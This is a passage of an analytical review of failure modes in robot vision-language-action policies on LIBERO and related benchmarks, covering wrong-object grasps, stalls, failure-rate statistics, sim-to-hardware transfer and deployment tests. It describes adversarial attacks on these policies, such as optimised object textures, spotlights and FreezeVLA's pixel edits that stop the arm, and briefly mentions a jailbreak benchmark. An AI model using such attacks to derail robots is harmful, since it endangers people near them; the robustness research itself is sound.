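The transfer tests also make the outsider's job easier because the surrogate and the victim are usually both trained for LIBERO, so they have learned the same tasks with the same objects and camera views. A company's own policy, trained on private recordings from a different workplace, might share fewer weaknesses with a public surrogate. A tester can still use the surrogate to generate candidate textures easily. If the real policy fails with one of them, the failure is genuine however the tester found the texture, but a policy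 that withstands them all could still fail with a texture optimised on its own weights.

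## Why a policy reaches for the wrong object or stops

Suppose someone tells a robot to pick up the butter, and it goes to a can of soup instead. There are at least four possible causes:

- The policy confuses the two objects, perhaps because they share a colour or shape.
- It moves to the place where the butter stood during training.
- It makes too little use of the instruction and carries out another task it has learned.
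- The image is unlike the training data, so the output is unreliable. The arm may then drift, shake or stop.

A video of the failure is compatible with all four explanations. So is an attention map that is bright on the soup, because the map shows which part of the image mattered but not why. Interventions, in which researchers change one thing and run the policy again, provide stronger evidence. For example, if they swap the butter and the soup, a policy that recognises butter will go to its new position, while one that has memorised where the butter was will go to the old one, where the soup now is.

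### What LIBERO-PRO changes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, built tests like this from the LIBERO tasks. Three of their changes matter most here:

- **Position swap.** Objects trade places, and the instruction stays the same.
- **Object change.** Objects get a new colour, texture or size but stay where they were.
- **Task change.** The scene is familiar but the goal is new, such as putting a plate on the cabinet instead of a bowl.

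A policy that repeats its training movements can still pass the object test, because they remain correct there. The other two tests require different movements.

Zhou and colleagues also describe individual cases in which the instruction was impossible to follow. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it picked up the salad dressing as usual.

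These interventions show that the movement did not depend on seeing the right object or receiving a meaningful instruction. But the first two scenes are not feasible, so a worst-case search should not count them as failures. In the third, it is reasonable for the robot to guess its usual task in that scene.

### Two sets of scores for π0.5

Two papers from November 2026 give π0.5's scores on these tests. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its scores from the first version of *LIBERO-PRO* and averages them over the four suites. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) ran the policy themselves for *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*.

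| Source | Positions swapped | Objects restyled | Instruction reworded | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 20.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.75% |
| Gökmen and colleagues | 26.6% | 86.5% | 96.4% | 26.0% |

π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts. Restyling the objects therefore costs it about ten points at most, while swapping their positions costs at least 70. The two scores for restyled objects are almost ten points apart, which is too much to be chance with 800 rollouts in the smaller test. Some detail of the set-up probably differs.

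Many of the swapped scenes are feasible. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a small policy on rearranged scenes, and it succeeded in 94% of swap rollouts on the Object suite and about half of those on Spatial and Long. They kept scenes where objects collide at the start, so some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable.

The two task-change scores differ much more, probably because of a mismatch in the benchmark's code. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the released code gives the policy the old instruction but checks whether it completed the new task. A robot that followed instructions perfectly would therefore score close to zero. Singh and Kanjilal cite a separate run of π0.5 with the new instruction, which scored 26%, the same as in Gökmen and colleagues' test. However, Gökmen and colleagues do not say which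 instruction they used, and Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which one each policy on the public leaderboard received.

The 0.75% score is therefore poor evidence of memorisation. Tang and colleagues cite it when they write that π0.5 tends to carry out the task it learned in that scene, but if the robot received the old instruction, it was right to do so. Their own policy, a general reasoning model trained by trial and error without demonstrations, scored 57.4%. Its lead over π0.5 is 57 points with the original score and 31 with the newer score of 26%. The newer score is still far below π0.5's ordinary success rate, so new goals remain a serious problem.

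### Familiar movements, adjusted by sight

To find out what π0.5 does when it fails, Chen and colleagues corrected the instruction problem, made targeted changes to LIBERO tasks and labelled 381 rollouts. In 69% of them, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the scene's original task and sometimes another task from the training data. In 27%, it did what the changed task required, or came close. Only 4% had no coherent movement. Another policy, GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests. These shares depend on which changes the researchers chose.

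π0.5 seems to have learned roughly where to go and to use the camera to aim at whatever object is there. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the policy followed it, so it was not simply returning to fixed coordinates. When they swapped two objects, it often went to whichever one now stood in the target's old place. When they did both, it followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine rollouts.

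Zhou and colleagues describe a cruder failure, in which the gripper goes to the object's old location after even a small shift. But in their own tests, π0.5 sometimes succeeded until the shift reached about 0.4 simulator units, twice the limit for OpenVLA and π0.

A distractor should therefore be especially harmful when it sits where the target usually is. The sharp drop in *LIBERO-VPro* is consistent with this, although the target there had also moved.

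The part of π0.5 that generates actions reads stored information from the vision-language part. Chen and colleagues then replaced this information with the version computed for another task whose target was also on the table. The gripper ended up nearer to that target in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of 200 control rollouts. The robot never completed the other task, and the replacement included image information as well as the instruction.

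A narrower test kept the image fixed and replaced only the effect of the instruction for a single output. The resulting shift in the action had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the substituted task's usual movement and 0.18 with those of other tasks. So the instruction does influence π0.5, but often by selecting a learned movement rather than identifying an object in the current scene.

### How demonstrations create the shortcut

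A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that works in its training data but not elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe the shortcuts available in LIBERO's demonstrations with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known:

> H(task | instruction) ≈ 0
>
> H(task | scene) ≈ 0

The instruction alone is usually enough to identify the task, and so is the scene, except in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. The demonstrations for each task also follow similar paths. A policy can therefore fit the data without learning to find the named object.

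In a very simple example from Gökmen and colleagues, a simulated gripper sees two objects and an instruction that names one of them, but every training demonstration goes to the nearer object. When the instruction named the farther one, the trained policy moved to the right point in only 0.3% of 300 tests. The policy always received the instruction, but using it would not have improved the policy's fit to the training data.

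More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the original LIBERO data, and scores for swaps and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below those for ordinary scenes. They then added mirrored scenes, in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on each demonstration together with its mirrored version. This raised π0.5's average success on position swaps from 36% to 59%, and most of the gain came from the added data.

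The wrong kind of variety can harm a policy. Chen and colleagues first mirrored the Object suite's scenes front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had little basis for choosing between the two movements. Success in ordinary scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

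On a real UR5e arm, a policy trained on 400 ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions. A policy trained with the new method, also on 400 demonstrations, succeeded in 35 of 40.

Training on varied data mainly removes a policy's dependence on the things that vary. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated objects in their 132,610 training examples but never changed their colours or textures, and their policy did worst on restyled objects in the Long suite. Their policy also receives a list of object positions. When they shuffled this list and left the camera images unchanged, success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This shows that the policy uses the listed positions, but π0.5 has no such list.

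### When the right movement is available but not chosen

A robot might also go to the wrong object because it cannot perform the right movement. Gökmen and colleagues tested this explanation by steering π0.5 without retraining it. They added learned offsets to its internal representation of the action, and these offsets pushed the gripper towards the correct position, which the simulator supplied.

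Steering raised success from 26.6% to 45.6% with swapped positions and from 26.0% to 52.1% on new tasks, while random offsets of the same size did not help. In many of the original failures, the policy could therefore already make the right movement but selected another. Around half of the steered rollouts still failed, so selecting the wrong movement is not the only problem. Steering also reduced success with restyled objects from 86.5% to 73.2%, because it sometimes disrupted movements that were already correct.

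A policy can choose the wrong object so consistently that running the scene again would not fix the failure. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the butter at the front. π0.5 starts from random noise each time it generates actions, but it picked up another object with all 32 noise samples that Gökmen and colleagues tried. With steering, it picked up the correct butter in 26 of 32.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, that a single demonstration can direct a pretrained policy towards a new task it otherwise fails. With the demonstration, the policy attempts roughly the right behaviour but does not reliably complete the task.

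### Similar objects, colour and lighting

Memorised positions do not explain every wrong-target failure. Kabir and colleagues found that distractors of the target's colour do far more harm than those of its shape, which is direct evidence that policies confuse similar objects. The individual wrong grasps reported in random clutter are weaker evidence, because the distractor's appearance and position changed together.

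The decoy bottle is a rare case in which researchers changed what a saliency map showed and the gripper followed the shift. But the texture may have affected the policy in other ways, so this does not prove that the saliency shift caused the movement.

Training a policy to withstand changes in lighting can make it worse at choosing the right object when colour is the only difference between the target and a distractor. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe and colleagues found that SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 81.2% of rollouts on LIBERO's Spatial suite under normal light, 15.4% under random coloured spotlights and none under an optimised spotlight.

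They then trained a second version on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It succeeded in 78.8% of rollouts under the optimised spotlight, but it had learned to do without colour. Converting its camera images to greyscale barely changed its success rate (79.4% in colour and 80.1% in grey), while the original version's rate dropped to zero.

Watanabe and colleagues tested the consequences on a real arm that had to choose between a red ball and a blue one. They also trained a third version, which kept hue fixed and varied the other image properties. Converting their percentages into counts gives these results for 80 trials under normal light:

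| Policy | Training images | Succeeded | Grasped the wrong ball | Failed another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Unaltered | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA | Hue varied | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | Hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5 | Unaltered | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5 | Hue varied | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5 | Hue fixed | 41 | 39 | 0 |

When its training images varied in hue, SmolVLA chose the wrong ball almost as often as the right one. Keeping hue fixed prevented this with little loss of robustness. Under the spotlight, the fixed-hue version succeeded in 71 of 80 trials and grasped the wrong ball in only two. The trade-off between robustness to lighting and choosing the right ball therefore comes from how the training images vary, and it can be avoided.

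π0.5 chose between the balls more or less at random whatever the training images. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its pretraining, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The π0.5 that Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned usually picked the right block from among others of the same shape, which it could hardly have done without using colour. The fine-tuning data or some other part of the set-up probably matters as well.

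### Three ways to run out of time

Many failed rollouts end at the time limit, but they can look very different:

- **No movement.** The commands are close to zero, and the arm stays still or hovers.
- **Repeated movement.** The arm keeps repeating an action, such as closing and reopening the gripper.
- **Timeout during progress.** The robot is still advancing the task but is too slow.

Only the first two are stalls. More time would help in the third case but probably not in the others, so extending the limit is a simple way to tell them apart. Some limits are unrelated to the robot's movement. In 33% of Tang and colleagues' rollouts on the Long suite, the reasoning model filled its memory for text and images before finishing.

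Gökmen and colleagues used an automatic rule to detect when a robot was stuck, as part of a recovery method they adapted from earlier work. A robot counts as stuck if its gripper moves less than 2 cm over six policy calls while far from its target, or if the gripper closes on two calls in a row during an incorrect approach. Each call produces ten actions in LIBERO, so six calls last three seconds at 20 actions a second. A stuck robot returns to an earlier position and looks for another route.

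This recovery method barely changed π0.5's success rate with swapped positions (26.6% before and 27.1% after). Stalls may therefore cause few of those failures, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that most failed rollouts follow a coherent but wrong movement. The recovery method may also have been too weak to free a stuck robot.

In a closed loop, a single command too small to move the arm can lead to a lasting stop. Gökmen and colleagues found that π0.5's output is almost fully determined by its input. Changing the random starting noise by one unit changes each action value by only about a thousandth on average. If the arm doesn't move, the next image will be almost identical, so the next command will probably be too small as well. This explanation is an inference from how the policy works. Nudging a stalled arm by a centimetre and checking whether it resumes the task would test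 it.

A policy can similarly repeat motions when two images produce opposite commands. In *UniTexture*, a repainted object made π0.5's arm alternate between moving up and correcting downwards. Because the texture was changed deliberately, this shows that an object's appearance can cause contradictory actions. For ordinary distractors, the evidence of stalls comes mainly from videos, such as one of a gripper repeatedly grasping and releasing a Pepsi can.

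*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that an image can stop a VLA from moving. But its attack edits pixels in the camera image, which allows much finer control than moving or repainting an object, so the paper does not show that a misplaced mug could have the same effect.

Some common measures of disruption cannot distinguish a stall from drift. Watanabe and colleagues measured how far the gripper was from its normal path at each moment. On the Spatial suite, this distance averaged 12 cm in the rollouts that random spotlights caused to fail. An arm that stops also falls behind its normal path, so either failure could produce that average. The largest deviation under an optimised spotlight was 115.5 cm, which is probably too far for an arm that had stopped. A search for stalls would need to record the gripper's speed and how often it opens and closes, as well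 as its distance from the normal path.

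## What a found failure says about a deployed robot

Searches have found object positions and surface patterns that make policies fail in most simulated attempts. Anyone deciding whether to put a robot running such a policy in a home or factory has to judge how much these failures should count against it.

### Does a failure exist, which is likeliest, and how often?

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in testing an autonomous system. Let p(x) be the probability of failure in scene x, as before, and let u(x) be how often that scene occurs in use. The tasks are then:

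> falsification: find any scene in which the system fails
>
> most-likely failure analysis: among the scenes in which it fails, find the one with the highest u(x)
>
> failure probability estimation: calculate the average of p(x), weighted by u(x)

A worst-case search does only the first of these. It looks for a high p(x) and ignores u(x), so the scene it returns may be very rare. Suppose a robot clears a kitchen counter on which someone has left a mug:

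| Position of the mug | Share of attempts | Failure rate there | Added to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the kettle | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01 points |
| Beside the plate | 5% | 20% | 1.00 points |
| Anywhere else | 94.99% | 1% | 0.95 points |

The overall failure rate is 1.96%. A perfect worst-case search would return the position behind the kettle, which causes about one in every 196 failures. Fixing the failures there would make almost no difference to the owner, while fixing those beside the plate would halve the total.

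*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failure. Q-DEG avoids that by rewarding variety, but the number of scenes in its archive doesn't indicate how often a deployed robot would meet them.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely one. The estimate requires a model of u(x), which Corso and colleagues say can come from expert knowledge or from data. For a kitchen robot, collecting that data would mean recording where people leave their mugs. *Eva-VLA*, Q-DEG and the texture searches use no such model.

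With a model of u(x), a found failure can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to estimate the failure rate. Importance sampling tests dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then gives their results less weight to compensate. In the earlier example, a mug causes failure only in a patch covering 1% of the table. A tester who knows about the patch puts the mug there in 50 of 100 rollouts. Each failure in the patch counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Fifty failures in the patch add up to one failure per 100 rollouts, the correct rate of 1%.

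The answer depends on the assumed 1%. If the patch is next to the sink and people leave the mug there 10% of the time, the true failure rate is 10%, and more rollouts won't reveal the mistake.

### From a found scene to an unsafe robot

The argument from a found failure to the conclusion that a robot is unsafe to deploy has four premises:

- The scene is feasible.
- The scene occurs in use, or someone can arrange it.
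- The failure carries over from the simulator to hardware.
- The failure does harm.

The found failure also has to be more than bad luck. Suppose a search tests 800 scenes four times each, as Q-DEG's did, and the policy has a true failure rate of 25% in every one of them. The probability of at least three failures in four rollouts is

> 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 5.1%

so about 41 scenes will appear to have a failure rate of 75% or more. None of them is worse than the other 759.

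Fresh tests solve this with a moderate number of extra rollouts. In 20 new rollouts, a scene with a true failure rate of 25% will fail about five times and has only a 1.4% chance of failing ten or more times. A scene with a true rate of 75% has a more than 99% chance of failing that often. Retesting all 41 scenes takes 820 rollouts, about a quarter of the original budget. The tester should leave each scene's original four results out of the new estimate, because they are why the scene was selected.

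### Is the scene feasible?

Retrained policies have succeeded in many of the scenes found by search, so the task was possible in those scenes, but some searches also allow object orientations in which no gripper could succeed.

Another check is to run a scripted controller, which follows programmed steps, on the same tasks. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a simulated test for industrial robot arms with 68 pick-and-place scenes. A scripted controller completed all 68, so the arm can physically do every task. But the script probably gets the object's position from the simulator, and if so, its success doesn't show that the camera images contain enough information to find the object. Having a person steer the arm using only those images would test both whether the arm can do the task and whether the images are sufficient.

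### Does the scene occur in use?

A failure rate of 1% can mean very different things for the people who own the robots. Suppose again that a mug in 1% of positions always makes the policy fail. In some homes the mug moves before every attempt, and in others it stays in one place for good:

| | Mug moves before every attempt | Mug never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over all homes | 1% | 1% |
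| Experience of the owners | Every home has about one failure in 100 attempts | One home in 100 has constant failure |
| Chance that a second attempt fails after a first failure | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that a trial with 100 attempts in each of ten homes shows no failure | 0.004% | 90% |

A trial of a thousand attempts in ten homes will almost certainly reveal the problem if the mug moves. If the mug stays in the same place, the trial will probably miss the problem, and more attempts in the same homes would not help. Real homes fall between these two cases. An owner whose robot fails every day may eventually move the mug, though nothing about the failure shows that the mug is the cause.

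Workplaces may also use the same arrangement at many sites. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. If 1,000 robots shared one policy and each had its own fixed layout, with a 1% chance that the layout made the policy fail, about ten robots would fail constantly. If they all worked at identical stations, either all of them would fail constantly or none would.

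Many found scenes are too specific to occur by accident, which counts against this premise. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues spread out the settings their search had found, most of the harm disappeared. A ball with an optimised pattern also won't end up on a table by chance.

u(x) no longer matters when an attacker chooses the scene. Patterned objects have misled real robot arms, not just simulated ones, in several small tests. But a person who can reach into the robot's workspace can also cover the camera or take the target away. An optimised object is a more serious threat when it looks harmless and keeps working after the person has left, or when the attacker can get it into many workplaces at once, for instance as packaging.

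### Does it carry over to hardware?

Kim's results show how much a policy's performance can change between two simulators. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, on the demonstrations for LIBERO's Spatial suite, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts. The same trained policy failed in all 68 of *ROBOGATE*'s scenes, which run in a different simulator, Isaac Sim. The other six VLAs that Kim tested, including π0 and OpenVLA, also failed in all of them.

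Twenty of the 68 scenes were nominal, with standard lighting, standard objects and the target in the centre. A worst-case search would be pointless for a policy that fails in these scenes, because no other scene could be worse.

Kim describes the result as a gap between simulators, with the environment, camera and instructions held fixed. But Kim also lists different objects, table shapes and camera placements among the likely causes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. Kim rules out a fault in the test software because the scripted controller succeeded. That check would probably miss a fault that affects only the VLAs, such as an error in the camera images or in converting the policy's outputs to arm movements. In all 68 attempts, the fine-tuned GR00T closed its gripper without touching the object, after 2.2 seconds on average. Badly scaled movements could cause this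 as easily as a failure to recognise the object.

A policy's success rate in one simulator is weak evidence of its success rate in a different set-up, and the failures found in that simulator are weak evidence of where the policy will fail elsewhere. A mug position that makes a policy fail a LIBERO task may be harmless on a real table, and the real robot may fail under other conditions.

Testing one found scene on hardware can be quick. If a policy normally fails in 4% of attempts, it would fail three times in a row by chance only about once in 15,600 sets of three attempts, so three straight failures would be strong evidence that the scene is harmful. They would be weak evidence for a policy like the π0 in *Distracted Robot*, which failed in 53% of its attempts on a real arm and would fail three times in a row about 15% of the time. Alternating the harmful placement with a harmless one would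 separate the effect of the scene from the policy's general weakness. Most of the hardware tests of searched scenes lack this control.

### Does the failure do harm?

A robot that hasn't put the bowl on the plate after 14 seconds has failed its LIBERO task, but it may not have hurt anyone or broken anything. Two sample requirements from Corso and colleagues show the difference. One requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. The other forbids two aircraft from ever being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at once. LIBERO's goals resemble the vehicle's, so a search that uses LIBERO's score finds cases where the robot doesn't finish the task. To find dangerous behavior, the search needs a requirement like the one for aircraft.

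In Kim's tests, SmolVLA and the fine-tuned GR00T both failed every attempt, but SmolVLA collided with something in 66 of 68 attempts and GR00T in none. *ROBOGATE* treats collisions as safety violations and timeouts as poor performance. This distinction is rough, since any contact between the arm and an object other than the target counts as a collision, whether the arm brushes a cardboard box or knocks over a bottle of acid. A timeout can also be dangerous, for example if the robot stops while holding a hot pan over a child's seat.

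The harm from a failure often depends on the robot's surroundings. A fence around an arm protects people from a wild movement, and a later inspection can catch a wrong part, but a home may have neither. A robot can also do harm while succeeding at its task, as when the policies in *EnvTrap* picked up the right object and let a heavier one fall. A search only for failed tasks would miss those cases.

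### What zero failures establishes

A tester who runs n random trials and sees no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test still leaves plausible:

> (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is approximately −ln(0.05). With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, below 1% after 300, and below 0.1% after 3,000.

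This bound limits only the average failure rate over the scenes from which the tester drew the trials. The worst case could still be a 100% failure rate in some small patch of the table.

The trials also have to be independent. In the example of the mug that never moves, 100 attempts in each of ten homes test only ten arrangements, so n is 10 rather than 1,000. If the robot completes them all without a failure, the exact bound is 26%, not the 0.3% that n = 1,000 would give, and the robot could still fail every time in as many as a quarter of all homes. A policy update creates a similar problem, because the old trials tested a different program.

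The formula doesn't apply to a worst-case search that finds nothing, because the search didn't draw its scenes at random. Five hundred successes could come from a thorough search of the whole table or from an optimiser that ran most of its trials in one harmless corner. Corso and colleagues consider a system safe if testers find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, which leaves the testers to decide what is adequate.

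### Sampling near the failure boundary

A tester can also look for the boundary between scenes in which a robot usually succeeds and scenes in which it usually fails. Kim did this for the scripted controller, using a simulated Franka arm and eight scene parameters, including the object's friction, mass, size and shape and the number of obstacles (zero to five):

1. Kim spread 10,000 rollouts evenly over the whole range of parameters. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of them.
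2. For each continuous parameter, Kim divided the range into ten bins and found those with a success rate between 30% and 70%.
3. Kim ran another 10,000 rollouts in the region where these bins overlap. The arm succeeded in 63.9%.

The same controller failed in 67% of the first batch, 36% of the second and 51% of the two combined. All three rates depend on where Kim chose to sample, so a searched sample like this can't be used to estimate how often the controller would fail in a factory.

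The combined results give a formula for the friction at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) has a 50% chance of success:

> friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For an object of 0.1 kg, the answer is 0.43. For 1 kg, the formula gives 0.82, although the paper's text states 0.62.

Kim suggests turning such boundaries into operating rules, for example not using the arm for objects with friction below 0.49. A boundary is more useful to a factory than a single worst scene, because staff can check their parts against it. But the arm still fails half the time at the boundary. *ROBOGATE* requires 92% of grasps to succeed, and according to the same fitted model, a 0.1 kg object would need a friction of about 1.11 to reach that level, close to the highest value tested (1.2). For objects heavier than about 0.25 kg, no friction in the tested range would be enough. These figures average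 over size, shape and the other parameters, so some individual parts would do better.

It is also unclear how much the focused sampling helped. Kim trained a model to predict failures and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. This share rose from 75.4% when the model was trained on the first batch to 78.0% when it was trained on both batches. Kim reports no comparison with a model trained on 20,000 evenly spread rollouts, which would show whether the location of the extra rollouts mattered or only their number.

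The number of obstacles had no clear effect on the scripted controller. The controller doesn't interpret camera images, so objects can't distract it, and the map mostly describes the physics of gripping. Applying the method to distractors would require a VLA that succeeds in at least some of the scenes, and the parameters would have to include the distractor's position.

### What an approval test would have to require

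Kim writes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which set safety requirements for industrial robots, offer limited guidance on learned policies. *ROBOGATE* proposes a test that a policy passes only if it meets five requirements at once:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |
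| Average time per attempt | At most 1.1 times the baseline |

A policy could satisfy the ban on collisions by completing all 68 scenes without one and still have a true collision rate of about 4%. A policy could also meet the 92% requirement while failing every time in one of every 13 scenes.

*ROBOGATE* also combines its measures into a score out of 100. The fine-tuned GR00T never succeeded but scored 49 because it avoided collisions and finished quickly. The scripted controller succeeded every time and scored 76, so a buyer who saw only the scores would badly underestimate the difference between them.

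A fixed list of scenes makes tests easy to repeat and compare, but it can't include the weak points of a policy that doesn't exist yet. An and colleagues found that different policies had different blind spots. Kim also recommends training on the recorded failures, but good results on those scenes would then be weaker evidence of how a policy will perform on new ones.

An approval test could instead require a new search for every policy, with a stated budget and set of allowed scenes. The pass mark would be hard to choose. If a policy passed only when the search found no failures, probably no current VLA would pass, and developers would have a reason to prefer weak searches. A rule that fails a policy when the search finds a scene leading to a dangerous collision, confirmed by fresh rollouts, would be closer to what a regulator cares about.

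### A 96% success rate on a car-parts line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robot picked up loose metal brackets and put them in designated containers while a second model tracked the overall workflow. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the project is still a proof of concept.

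This is better evidence of how often failures occur than any simulated search, because the robot handled real parts in a working plant. It is also evidence about whether performance carries over to a new setting. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance dropped only slightly when the system moved to the real line.

Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials behind the average, the length of the task or the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Without the number of trials, the precision of the average is unknown. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas with 960 in 1,000 the margin would be little more than one point either way.

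The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it is measured per bracket or per container. If the robot places 96% of brackets correctly and a container needs ten, it would fill only 66% of containers without an error, whereas a 96% rate per container would mean it handles about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

The failures could also be concentrated in one kind of part. If the line used 25 kinds of bracket in equal numbers and the robot could never pick up one of them, the success rate could still be 96%, but every car that needed that bracket would be affected. Failures also differ in severity. A dropped bracket wastes a few seconds, while a wrong one in the right container could reach the assembly line.

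At the same time, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a safety benchmark of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them. The benchmark varies the instructions rather than the scene, and the model tested is not the one that controls the robot's arms.

A search for harmful scenes could be practical at a station like this, because a factory controls most of what the camera sees. The allowed set would be things that happen there, such as tangled brackets, a glove left in the bin, a shinier finish from a new supplier, or low sun through a window. Staff could also estimate how often each one occurs, information that the searches on LIBERO lack.
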